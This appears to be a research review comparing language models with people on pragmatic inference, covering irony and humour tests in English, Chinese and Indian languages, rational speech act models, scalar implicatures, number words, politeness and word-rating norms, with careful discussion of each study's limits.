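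The eight models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.5-Flash, three sizes of Qwen3 and three sizes of Llama 3. Each model answered every question with three wordings of the prompt. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or reduced it as far as they could.

All eight models did worse on television dialogue than on written scenarios in both languages. Across humour, irony and maxims, their average accuracy fell from about 65% to 50% in English and from about 61% to 48% in Chinese. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models had more trouble combining information from several turns and recognising unstated social cues. The drop could also have other causes. PragMega has been public for years, so some models may have been trained on its questions, although the television scripts are public too. Different people also wrote the wrong options for the two sets of questions. The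 study can't show how much people's accuracy would have fallen, because it didn't test people on the written scenarios.

Ten native speakers of each language answered the dialogue questions. All were students at the University of Cambridge.

| Dialogue questions | People | Gemini-3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 66% | 78% | 62% | 42% |
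| English irony | 85% | 95% | 85% | 54% |
| English maxims | 79% | 87% | 65% | 53% |
| Chinese humour | 67% | 85% | 78% | 42% |
| Chinese irony | 90% | 95% | 78% | 52% |
| Chinese maxims | 91% | 90% | 88% | 49% |

Gemini scored higher than the average person on five of the six tests and one point lower on the sixth. DeepSeek scored higher than people on Chinese humour and matched them on English irony. The other six models scored below people on every test. The largest Llama model got 10% of the Chinese humour questions right, less than the 20% expected from guessing.

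The averages in the last column therefore cover mostly small or older models. They are a poor guide to whether the best available model understands such dialogue as well as people do.

Gemini's lead is not secure either, because each test has only 20 questions. One question is worth 5 percentage points, so the 12-point lead on English humour is a difference of two to three questions. The correct answer to a humour question is also whatever the scriptwriter wrote, so a participant who thought another ending was funnier would lose a point without having misunderstood anything. Cao and colleagues treat their human scores as descriptive and leave them out of their statistical tests.

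The yes-or-no exchanges can be roughly compared with the earlier study. Gemini answered 85.8% of the English ones correctly, and people in that study averaged 86.2% on 600 of the same exchanges. The other models' results are harder to explain. DeepSeek scored 65.8%, below the smallest Qwen model's 75.1%, even though DeepSeek did much better on almost everything else.

### Literal errors in people and models

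Cao and colleagues report that literal errors make up a larger share of models' errors than of people's. On the television dialogue, this held for all three phenomena in both languages. The gap was widest for Chinese irony, where 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of people's.

The human percentage is based on only 20 errors, three of them literal, because ten people answered 20 questions each and got 90% right. If the errors were independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. This range is probably too narrow, since several errors may have come from the same person or the same question. But the whole range is well below the models' 76%, so literal errors very likely did make up a larger share of errors for the eight models taken together than for people.

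But most of the models' errors came from the weaker ones. The eight models gave 229 wrong answers about Chinese irony. Gemini gave 3 of them, the largest Qwen model 9 and DeepSeek 13. The other five models gave 204, or 89%, so the 76% figure mainly describes those five.

The paper's appendix gives each model's errors separately. Each percentage in the table below is the average of the shares for humour, irony and maxims. The human averages and error counts are calculated from the published percentages.

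| | English: literal share | English: wrong answers | Chinese: literal share | Chinese: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42% | 140 | 15% | 105 |
| All eight models | 52% | 726 | 47% | 751 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 53 | 66% | 33 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 47% | 24 | 17% | 18 |

Gemini's literal share was close to people's in both languages. In Chinese, DeepSeek, the second-best model overall, made far more literal errors than people did, so the tendency is not limited to small models. The evidence about Gemini is thin, though, because its 18 wrong answers in Chinese could come from as few as six questions, each asked in three wordings. The results neither show that Gemini errs just as people do nor support the claim that it errs more literally.

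Another problem with the comparison is that people and weak models get different questions wrong. A weak model may fail an easy question where the literal reading is the only plausible wrong answer, while people may err mostly on questions with several defensible interpretations. The two groups would then make different kinds of errors even if they read each question in similar ways. A researcher could avoid this by comparing errors only on questions that both groups sometimes get wrong.

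Literal answers can also be counted as a share of all answers, which is a better guide to whether a model is likely to misread an ironic remark than their share of its mistakes. On Chinese irony, the eight models took the remark literally about 36% of the time, and people did so 1.5% of the time. Gemini made only three errors in 60 answers, so it took the remark literally at most 5% of the time.

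### Asking models to reason about the speaker

Cao and colleagues also tried two kinds of prompt that made the models write something before answering. Chain-of-thought prompts told the model to think step by step. Theory-of-mind prompts, named for the ability to reason about other people's mental states, asked what the speaker or character thinks, feels or intends. The model then received what it had written along with the question and chose an answer.

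Neither chain-of-thought nor theory-of-mind prompts helped every model. Theory-of-mind prompts raised the largest Llama model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.6% in English and from 54.3% to 60.8% in Chinese. Gemini's accuracy fell slightly in both languages with either prompt. Across all the models, chain of thought helped most on the yes-or-no exchanges, where it added 4.5 percentage points. Theory-of-mind prompts added 4.6 points on television dialogue, but this gain was not reliably larger than the gains on the other parts of the test.

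Chain-of-thought prompts slightly raised the share of errors that were literal, while theory-of-mind prompts lowered it. On the English written scenarios, the share was 79% with plain prompts, 80% with chain of thought and 73% with theory-of-mind prompts. The direction was the same in Chinese and on television dialogue, although there the theory-of-mind prompts lowered the share by less than two points. Some models switched from the literal option to another wrong one, so fewer literal errors did not always mean more correct answers.

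One version of the theory-of-mind prompt asked what the speaker meant "beyond the literal meaning" of the words. It produced the best results of the three versions, which is unsurprising because the wording is nearly an instruction to reject the literal option. The human participants received no such hint. Scores with this prompt therefore show what a model can do with help, and human scores should be compared with those from the plain prompts.

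Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tested six models on five kinds of PragMega question, leaving out humour and coherence, and put a summary of a linguistic theory into the prompt. One summary explained Grice's maxims, and the other explained Relevance Theory, which holds that listeners look for an interpretation that tells them enough to be worth the effort of working it out.

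GPT-4o scored 84.2% when it gave only an answer, 87.7% with chain of thought, and 94.0% with the summary of Grice. On irony, its scores were 69%, 86%, and 92%. All six models scored higher with the Grice summary than with either simpler prompt, but the smaller models' gains were often modest.

Sato and colleagues tested whether any impressive-sounding theory would have the same effect. When they told the models to reason according to graph theory, which is unrelated to the task, GPT-4o scored 84.0%. They also invented a theory that the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and listener are standing. GPT-4o scored 86.9% when the prompt described this theory in full and 90.0% when the prompt gave only its name, "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory". The latter score is almost the same as its 90.2% when the prompt named Gricean theory without explaining it.

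So part of the improvement probably came from the hint that the question was about implied meaning. The rest seems to depend on the summary's content, because neither the invented theory nor the unrelated ones helped as much as the full summary of Grice's theory. That summary is close to a set of instructions for solving the questions, because it describes how to look for a mismatch between the literal words and the maxims and then work out what else the speaker could mean.

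GPT-4o got nearly a third of the irony questions wrong when it gave only an answer, yet it could solve most of them with the right prompt. Its literal errors therefore showed that it didn't reliably use its knowledge of irony unprompted, rather than that it lacked this knowledge. People usually do use it unprompted.

Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the questions. GPT-4o got one question wrong with every prompt the researchers compared. In it, a new pupil has done badly in her entrance exam, and a teacher tells the principal, "This one is really sharp." According to the answer key, he means that she is not very clever, but he could equally mean that the exam result is misleading. Sato and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may already be near the highest score these questions can meaningfully measure.

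*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) reports another case of GPT-4o scoring above people when given extra structure, in this case systems built around it that generate alternative meanings and expressions. On one dataset, three of the four versions were more accurate than people in every condition except the one about Grice's maxim of Quantity.

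### Differences between languages

On PILAPS, models from Chinese developers scored slightly higher in Chinese (70.7%) than in English (67.4%). The other four models averaged 66.1% in English and 56.3% in Chinese. Three of those four were Llama models, which averaged 57.0% in English and 44.2% in Chinese, while Gemini scored about 93% in both. The drop therefore reflects the Llama models more than models from English-speaking countries in general. Cao and colleagues suggest it may be due to the small share of multilingual text in Llama 3's training data, roughly 8%.

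*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote all 578 items from scratch, so the questions cover customs that a translation from English would miss. When Tamil hosts tell departing guests to "wet your hands and go", they are inviting them to stay for a meal. None of the models understood this, and they took it either as advice about hygiene or as an instruction to go home and eat. When a Punjabi parent talks of bathing in the Ganges once a daughter is married, the parent is expressing relief at having fulfilled a major duty, but every model predicted a trip to the river.

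Singh and colleagues included a literal option among the wrong answers to many of the multiple-choice questions. When the models answered these questions incorrectly, they chose the literal option 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice. This agrees with the PILAPS results for weaker models. The result can't show that the models were more literal than people, because the study reports no human accuracy on these questions. The answer key also depends heavily on a single item writer for each language, although the whole team reviewed every item.

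The question format greatly affected the models' scores. In a second task, the models read a passage and a statement and had to say whether the statement followed from the passage, contradicted it or did neither. Every model did worse on this task than on multiple choice in every language. Gemma-4-31B, the best model overall, got 86% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 43% on the second task. When the correct answer was "contradiction", the models chose it only 23% of the time, and 54% of the time they said that the statement followed.

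Singh and colleagues take this as further evidence of literal reading, because many of the statements match what the speaker literally said. But a model that overused the label "follows" would produce a similar result. A control set of literal passages, paired with statements that contradict them, would help separate the two explanations.

Models were less accurate when the researchers wrote the items in Latin letters, as many people in India do when they type messages. Across the multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 70.6% in Latin letters and 76.5% in each language's own script. For Qwen3-32B in Malayalam, the difference was 23 points. The words and implied meanings were the same in both versions, so some of the errors in Latin letters must come from trouble reading the text.

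A model may misinterpret a customary phrase because it doesn't know the custom, even if it can reason about what speakers mean. A person who had learned Tamil from a textbook might also take the remark about wet hands literally for this reason. To distinguish the two problems, a researcher could add a sentence to the story explaining that hosts use the phrase to offer food. A model that then chose the right answer had probably not known the custom, while one that still chose the literal option would have a more general problem working out what the host meant.

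## Testing graded and interactive pragmatic reasoning

A multiple-choice score doesn't show how strongly a model draws an inference. If 60% of people take "The film was good" to mean that it wasn't excellent, a model that always chooses that answer gets full marks, even though it draws the inference more consistently than people do. Lombardi and Lenci, in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, criticise studies that assume a single correct interpretation, because people's judgements of implicatures vary a great deal.

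Researchers can avoid the problem by asking people and models how likely each interpretation is, or by having them write something for other people to interpret. Such studies can also help explain a model's mistakes by testing separately whether the model has the knowledge an inference requires and whether it uses that knowledge.

### The rational speech act model

To predict how strong an inference should be, researchers often use the rational speech act model, a probabilistic model in which listener and speaker reason about each other. The cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced it in 2012. It turns Grice's idea, that listeners ask why a cooperative speaker chose these words, into three equations:

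Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) × P(m)

Speaker: S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(m | u) − C(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

Here u is an utterance and m is a possible meaning. P(m) is the prior probability of m, before anyone speaks. ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if u is literally true of m and 0 otherwise. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length, and α is the speaker's rationality, which sets how strongly she favours the most informative words. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one divides the results by their total to make them add up to 1.

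Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. A speaker wants to pick out one of them and may use any single colour or shape word. Each object is equally likely to be the one she means, and all the words are equally easy to say. She says "blue".

The literal listener divides the probability equally among the objects that fit the word:

| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
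|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a rationality of 1, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to its score in her object's column. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both score 1/2, so she says each half the time. For the blue circle, "blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1. These scores total 3/2, so she says "blue" 1/3 of the time and "circle" 2/3 of the time.

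When the pragmatic listener hears "blue", it compares how likely the speaker would be to say that word for the square and for the circle. The speaker would say it 1/2 of the time for the square and 1/3 of the time for the circle, so the square gets (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60% and the circle gets 40%. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available.

With a rationality of 4, the speaker raises each score to the fourth power before dividing. For the blue square, the two words still have equal scores. For the blue circle, "blue" now scores 1/16 and "circle" 1, so she says "blue" 1/17 of the time. The pragmatic listener gives the square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/17), or about 89%. Researchers often choose the rationality that best fits human answers, so a good fit to one answer proves little, and it is better to test whether one value fits many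 different answers.

The result also depends on which words the speaker could have used. If she didn't have the word "circle", she would always say "blue" for the blue circle, and the pragmatic listener would assign a probability of 2/3 to the circle and 1/3 to the square. Researchers usually write the list of alternatives by hand, which is hard to do for ordinary conversation. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, had language models write the list. The models proposed suitable alternatives, but when assessing them, they were better at intuitive judgements than at applying theoretical measures.

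### From "some" to "not all"

"Some cookies were eaten" is literally true even if all of them were. Listeners often infer "not all" because a speaker who knew that all were eaten could have said so. This is a scalar implicature, in which using a weaker word suggests that a stronger one doesn't apply. If "not all" and "all" are equally likely beforehand, the speaker can say only "some" or "all", and the speaker's rationality is set at 1, a pragmatic listener who hears "some" gives "not all" a probability of 75%.

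People don't always draw this inference. Whether they do depends partly on the question the speaker is answering, as *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) notes. Politeness can also cancel the inference, according to *When Do LLMs Say “Some”?*. A colleague who says that some people found a talk too long may be saying “some” to spare the presenter's feelings.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models infer "not all" from "some" in 46 sentences from recorded telephone conversations. For the sentence "Some places nail them for tax," people rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that not all places do this, while models said whether that was true. By the study's measure, both people and Gemma 3 27B recognised the implicature in every sentence.

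The researchers then removed the original sentences and asked the models only whether claims such as "Not all places nail them for tax" were true. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got a perfect score. Claims with "not all" are usually true, so these models could answer correctly without inferring anything from the word "some". Their perfect scores reflect knowledge about the world, or perhaps a habit of accepting "not all", but don't show that the models can reason about a speaker.

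In a harder test, the speaker went on to take back what she had implied, for example by adding "I think they all do that now." To succeed, a model first had to find the implied meaning more likely true than false, and then give it a lower probability after the second remark. This part of the study also used 144 written dialogues and 50 exchanges from real conversations. The table gives the best model's score in each case:

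| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the implied meaning, written dialogues | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Recognising the implied meaning, real conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Recognising and revising it, written dialogues | 90% | 76% (Qwen3 32B Thinking) |
| Recognising and revising it, real conversations | 72% | 40% (Qwen3 32B Thinking) |

These scores are only roughly comparable. People passed the recognition test if their ratings were above their own averages, even if they weren't sure the implied meaning was true, whereas a model had to give that meaning a probability above 50%.

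To find out why the models failed to revise their answers, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues replaced the natural second remarks with outright denials of the implied meaning. The models did better, so they had evidently missed some of the indirect cancellations. But they still scored below 100% on most kinds of material, which suggests that some of their errors came from trouble with negation.

GPT-5.4 kept its original answer in 96% of the real conversations when the next remark was irrelevant. When the remark should have changed its answer, it succeeded in only 32%, whether the remark supported the implied meaning or cancelled it. The high score means little by itself, because a model that never changed its answers would get 100%. The low scores may be slightly unfair, because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten replies to each question. If all ten already accepted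 the implied meaning, a supporting remark could not raise the estimate.

For people, "some" strongly suggests "not all", but "warm" rarely suggests "not hot". Cho tested Qwen2-7B on 60 such word pairs. The model's answers barely varied between pairs when it answered a simple question by choosing between numbered options. Cho also asked about each sentence separately and compared how readily the model answered yes to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". With this method, the answers differed clearly between pairs. Their slope, from the pairs with the strongest inferences to those with the weakest, was −2.25, compared with about 0 for the numbered choice. So the model had some information about the differences that its numbered choices didn't reflect. But Cho gives no human rates for the pairs, so the slopes don't show whether the model separated the words by as much as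 people do.

Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, looked for the same information inside four other models. For each of 121 word pairs, Cho took a model's vector for a sentence such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and shifted it in the direction from the "all" version to the "not all" version. Equal shifts moved sentences towards the implied meaning but erased the model's original ordering of the word pairs. When Cho used larger shifts for pairs with stronger implicatures, some of that ordering remained, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39.

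Cho concludes that the models encode how strong each implicature is. The evidence for this is weak, because Cho set the size of the shifts and so supplied part of the difference between words. Cho also compared only vectors and didn't test whether the shifts would change a model's answers.

### Exaggerated and round prices

If a friend says his new kettle "cost a thousand dollars", most people will conclude that he paid too much, but not that he paid $1,000. The three equations can't produce this reading as they stand, because the literal listener rules out every other price. Justine Kao and colleagues solved this problem in 2014 by extending the model so that a meaning includes how the speaker feels about the price, and the speaker may want to convey the price, the feeling or both.

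For example, suppose that 99% of kettles cost $50 and the other 1% cost $1,000. One in ten people who pay $50 are annoyed about the price, as is everyone who pays $1,000. For simplicity, the speaker has one of two equally likely goals, to report the price or to convey his annoyance.

If he wants to report the price, he states it truthfully. If he wants to convey annoyance, he considers what a literal listener would conclude from each statement. "It cost $1,000" would make her certain that he is annoyed, while "It cost $50" would make her only 10% sure. With a rationality of 1, he says "$1,000" with probability 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91, whatever he paid.

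The pragmatic listener hears "$1,000" and weighs two explanations:

- He paid $50 and is annoyed: 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.91 ≈ 0.045.
- He paid $1,000 and is annoyed: 0.01 × 1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.91) ≈ 0.0095.

She therefore gives $50 a probability of about 82% and is certain that he is annoyed. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) points out that the non-literal meaning appears only at this last step. A similar model can explain why someone in California might call a beautiful day "terrible".

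In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) used this model to find out where language models go wrong. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about kettles, watches and laptops. In each question, a buyer stated a price, and the language model gave the probability that the item had really cost a certain amount. They compared the answers with those Kao and colleagues had collected from people.

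The models mostly took the prices too literally. People were also slightly more inclined to take a price such as $51 as exact than a price such as $50, but the models treated the round numbers as more exact.

To test whether the language models had the necessary information about prices, the researchers asked them separately how likely each price was and how likely a buyer was to find it expensive. The models' answers had correlations with people's of 0.89 to 0.93 on the first question and 0.78 to 0.97 on the second. When the researchers put these estimates into the rational speech act model, its interpretations had correlations above 0.9 with people's, helped by the fact that they had adjusted two of its settings to fit the human data. The language models could therefore supply the necessary information but didn't combine it as people do.

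The prompts point to the same conclusion. Some included a worked example about a toaster that a buyer says cost $1,000:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Example about the speaker's goals | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Example about usual prices | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Example about both | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rational speech act model using the language model's own estimates | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

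The numbers are correlations with people's interpretations. In the last row, the language model also estimated how likely a speaker was to state each price.

The example about usual prices helped most. The example about goals ended with the same answer, a 75% chance that the toaster had really cost $50, so the advantage didn't come from giving away more of the answer. A reminder to consider what toasters usually cost was enough to make the models use much of their knowledge. The study covers only three products, though, and all three models date from 2024, so newer models may not need the reminder.

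### Understanding and giving clues

*On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu et al., 2025) tests both speaking and listening with a version of the party game Wavelength. A scale runs from 0 to 100 between two opposites, such as "hot" and "cold". The speaker sees a target number and gives a clue of at most a few words, and the listener guesses the number. For a target of 70, one person gave the clue "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3.

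The researchers chose 50 pairs of opposites and two targets for each pair, which made 100 problems. 708 people took part. Some wrote clues and others guessed from them, which let the researchers choose the best clue for each problem. They then collected 40 guesses for each chosen clue. They tested 13 models, from small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

The larger models guessed the targets from the clues about as accurately as people did. People's average guess missed the target by 9.0 points, compared with 8.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 9.9 for Qwen3 32B. The guesses of the best model in each family generally had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. The test used the clearest human clues, so the models might have differed more from people on vague ones.

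Individual guesses were less alike. For "early winter", people might guess anything from 60 to 80, while a model's guesses tended to cluster around one or two numbers. The researchers measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the guesses in one distribution would have to move to match the other. If everyone guesses 70 and a model always guesses 75, the Wasserstein distance is 5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1, its maximum, and would still be 1 if the model always guessed 5. The Wasserstein distance is therefore more informative on a numerical scale, where a small difference should count for less than a large one.

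Other tests have also found models more extreme than people. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people's average ratings were 2.07 for sentences with "even" and 4.31 for sentences with "only". The model made the same distinction but exaggerated it, with average ratings of 1.41 and 5.00.

The models were worse at giving clues. The researchers judged a clue by how far listeners' guesses fell from the target. For Qwen3 32B, they used both human listeners and the model itself:

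| Source of the clue | Average error, human listeners | Average error, Qwen3 32B as listener |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, clue only | 15.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, step-by-step reasoning | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, clue only, with rational speech act method | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, step-by-step reasoning, with rational speech act method | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| People | 9.0 | 9.9 |

In the rational speech act method, the model first proposes 32 clues. It then simulates the listener to estimate how likely each clue is to lead to the target. It chooses a clue with probability proportional to the clue's probability as a proposal multiplied by the estimated probability that the listener would guess correctly. For a target of 60 between "short" and "long", Qwen's clue without this method was "Jeans", which led people to guess 84.4 on average. With the method, it chose "Novella", and the average guess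 was 49.0. A person's clue, "Hollywood movie", led to an average guess of 59.

The model improved without further training or new information about jeans or novellas, so it already contained useful information that it didn't apply when it simply wrote a clue. Acting as a listener, it could identify which of its own clues would work better, though it didn't reliably choose those clues as a speaker.

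The same method didn't make the larger models more accurate listeners. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the models' guesses were already too concentrated for reweighting to change them much. The models' step-by-step reasoning also often included other clues the speaker could have given, so it may already have been doing part of what the method adds.

People's clues still beat the model's best when the listeners were human, though the comparison somewhat favours people because the researchers had picked the best of several human clues for each problem. But when Qwen3 32B judged the clues, its own beat people's. A test of how well a model communicates with people therefore needs human listeners.

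### Politeness in free production

Speakers also care about how their words will make the listener feel. Erica Yoon and colleagues studied this in 2020 with short scenes in which someone asks a speaker for an opinion of their work, such as a presentation. The speaker's true opinion ranges from 0 to 3 hearts, and her goal is to be informative, kind or both. She chooses from eight replies that combine "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". People who want to be both informative and kind about a poor performance often say it "wasn't terrible".

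Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the same task to 11 models. The rank correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for the smallest Llama model. The best large models also used "wasn't terrible" much as people did. But the models nearly always chose a single reply where people's choices varied, and they sometimes chose gentle replies even when the goal was only to be informative.

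The researchers then let 156 people and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, write their own replies. The negation that the first task was designed to test appeared in only 35 of the 527 replies that described the work with an adjective in this way. People and models more often used other means to soften criticism, such as a compliment followed by a suggestion.

Human evaluators preferred model-written replies over human-written ones 66% of the time. In another comparison, they chose between two replies from the same source, one written for the goal in the scene and one for a different goal. They picked the reply written for the scene's goal 65.9% of the time when people wrote the replies and 75.0% when models did. The models evidently adapted to the goals at least as clearly as people did.

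The evaluators only said which reply they preferred. They already knew the speaker's true opinion and didn't have to work it out from the reply, so this result need not conflict with the guessing game, where people gave better clues than Qwen3 32B. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some evaluators chose whichever reply sounded nicer. The models' lead was largest when the goal was to be informative, which fits this suspicion if people's replies were bluntest when they had that goal.

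The models also used different kinds of politeness than people did. Zhao and Hawkins distinguish positive politeness, such as compliments and showing interest, from negative politeness, such as hedging and indirectness. People hedged less when they liked the work, but the models kept hedging. A listener who expects sincere praise to be direct could take a hedged compliment as criticism.

It isn't clear whether the models lacked knowledge of how people give praise or had it and failed to use it. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training models to be harmless may have made them too cautious. Their first task shows no sign of this. Qwen2.5-72B matched people's choices about equally well with and without chat training, at 0.66 and 0.65, and Llama 3.1 70B did better with it, at 0.73 compared with 0.66. But Zhao and Hawkins didn't test the versions without chat training in free production, where the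 excess hedging appeared. They also didn't ask the models to praise good work as people would. If that instruction removed the hedging, it would show that the models already had the knowledge.

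## Comparing ratings of early-learned words

A listener has to understand the words, the speaker and the situation to interpret an ironic remark, so a wrong answer can have many causes. Researchers can simplify the task by asking a model to rate one word at a time, using words and scales from published norms of human ratings.

Trott collected word ratings from GPT-4 in an early systematic study, published in January 2024, to find out whether a model could help extend norms that are slow and expensive to collect. GPT-4's ratings correlated positively with people's on every attribute, from 0.39 for dominance (how much a word makes one feel in control) to 0.86 for how similar two words are. Hagihara and Miyazawa later applied the method to the words that children learn first, and tested whether a model's ratings are related to children's learning in the same way as people's.

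### Words, attributes and raters

Hagihara and Miyazawa had four models rate 695 English words from the vocabulary checklist. The models were GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model rated every word ten times on each of 21 attributes, and the researchers averaged the ten ratings. The table explains the main attributes.

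| Attribute | What the rater judges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Whether people know the meaning through the senses and action or mainly through language | "Peach" is high, "peace" is low |
| Bodily interaction | How easily a person can physically interact with the thing | "Fire" is low for a child, because it is dangerous |
| Iconicity | How much the form of the word resembles its meaning | "Zigzag" is high, "menu" is low |
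| Socialness | How much the word has to do with people and their relations | "Friend" and "share" are high |
| Association with babies | How strongly the word brings babies to mind | "Peekaboo" and "milk" are high |
| Valence | How pleasant the word makes a person feel | "Hug" is high |
| Arousal | How intense an emotion the word provokes | "Party" and "hate" are both high |
| Dominance | How much the word makes a person feel in control | "Successful" is high |

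Bodily interaction counts as two attributes, one for adults and one for children. The others are imageability (how easily a word calls up an image or a sound) and how strongly a word is connected to six senses (including the sense of one's own body) and to actions with five parts of the body.

All the human raters were adults, including those who judged how easily a child can interact with something. The study therefore compares models with adults' judgments of children's words. A model that rates "dog" exactly as adults do may still have a very different concept from that of a one-year-old who calls every four-legged animal a dog.

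Both GPT models and both Llama models date from mid-2024, so the exact correlations shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

Words with two meanings also complicate the comparison. The checklist separates "chicken" the animal from "chicken" the food, and the models rated them separately. The human norms mostly have a single rating for "chicken", which the researchers used for both. A model that correctly distinguished the two would therefore agree somewhat less with the human ratings, although such words make up only about 2% to 6% of the list.

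### Close agreement on some attributes and not on others

All four models had rank correlations above 0.82 with people on concreteness, imageability and both kinds of bodily interaction. Even without bodies, the models ranked words much as people did on how easily a body can interact with the things named. Hagihara and Miyazawa take this as evidence that word patterns in text contain knowledge about the physical world. The Llama models are better evidence for this than GPT-4o because they learned from text alone, while OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on images and sound.

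These high correlations partly reflect the mix of words on the list. Nearly half are nouns, most of which name things people can touch, and 111 are function words such as "of". A model that rated every noun 5, every verb and adjective 3 and every function word 1 would put most pairs of words in the right order for concreteness without distinguishing one noun from another.

Agreement was much lower on arousal and iconicity, with every correlation for arousal below 0.45. In the study that supplied the iconicity norms, people said each word aloud before rating it. Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest that models do badly on iconicity because they have never pronounced a word.

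But people's ratings of iconicity aren't very consistent either. Trott notes that two sets of human iconicity norms correlated at only 0.48 to 0.55, depending on whether the people in the older set heard or read the words. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the newer set at 0.63 and with the older one at 0.53 to 0.58, so GPT-4 matched each set slightly better than the two sets matched each other. A low correlation on iconicity is therefore weak evidence that a model's judgements differ from people's.

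Arousal has a similar problem. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's arousal ratings with two sets of human norms. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with one set and 0.43 with the other, while the two human sets correlated at 0.62 with each other. A researcher who used only the first set would conclude that GPT-4 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but with only the second, GPT-4 would seem to have trouble with arousal.

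Still, inconsistent norms can't fully explain the result for arousal. In the human norms that Trott used, people tended to rate pleasant words as more arousing, with a correlation of 0.31 between valence and arousal. In GPT-4's ratings of the same words, the correlation was −0.16. Random disagreement among people would weaken the correlation in the human norms, but it wouldn't make the one in GPT-4's ratings negative. GPT-4 seems to have applied the word "arousing" somewhat differently than people did, perhaps giving more weight to alarm and less to pleasant excitement.

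Hagihara and Miyazawa also gave the models between 10% and 50% of the human ratings as examples before asking for the rest, but this did not clearly improve the results. If the only problem had been how the models used the rating scale, that many examples should have helped.

### Function words

Agreement was lowest for function words in all four models, although these might seem the easiest words for a model trained on text. Averaged over attributes, their correlation was 0.13 lower than for nouns, 0.21 lower than for verbs and adjectives, and 0.17 lower than for the remaining words, such as "hello" and "moo". The distributions of ratings also differed most for function words, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

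People rated "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because", while GPT-4o gave all such words low concreteness ratings. Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest that this, too, may be because the models lack a body. The idea is plausible for "in", since a child can learn something about its meaning by putting blocks in a box, without a verbal explanation.

Part of the result could simply reflect how little function words differ from one another on many attributes. People have no clear basis for rating the taste of "of" as stronger than that of "the", so differences in the average taste ratings of these words are mostly chance, and no model could predict them. GPT-4o gave every function word the same rating for taste, and the other three models did so for both taste and smell. These answers seem reasonable, but a correlation can't be calculated from identical ratings, so the researchers had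 to leave these cases out. They also left out socialness, valence, arousal and dominance, because the human norms lacked ratings for more than 90% of the function words.

The same effect may help explain why agreement was lower for nouns than for verbs and adjectives. Most early nouns name concrete things, and when words are close together on a scale, small errors in the human averages can easily change their order.

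To separate the two explanations, a researcher could measure how much people agree when rating function words on each attribute, and compare the models with people only on attributes where people agree. People would probably agree on concreteness, since it makes sense to rate "in" as more concrete than "because". If the models still rated all function words alike on those attributes, the case for a real difference between models and people would be much stronger.

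### Predicting when children learn a word

The second part of the study used children's learning as an outside check. The researchers calculated each word's age of acquisition from Wordbank and correlated it with people's ratings of each attribute, then with each model's ratings. The models didn't estimate the ages.

A negative correlation means that children learn words with high ratings earlier. The correlation for human ratings of concreteness was −0.29. It was similar but slightly weaker for the models' ratings, at −0.24 for GPT-4o and −0.21 for the smaller Llama model.

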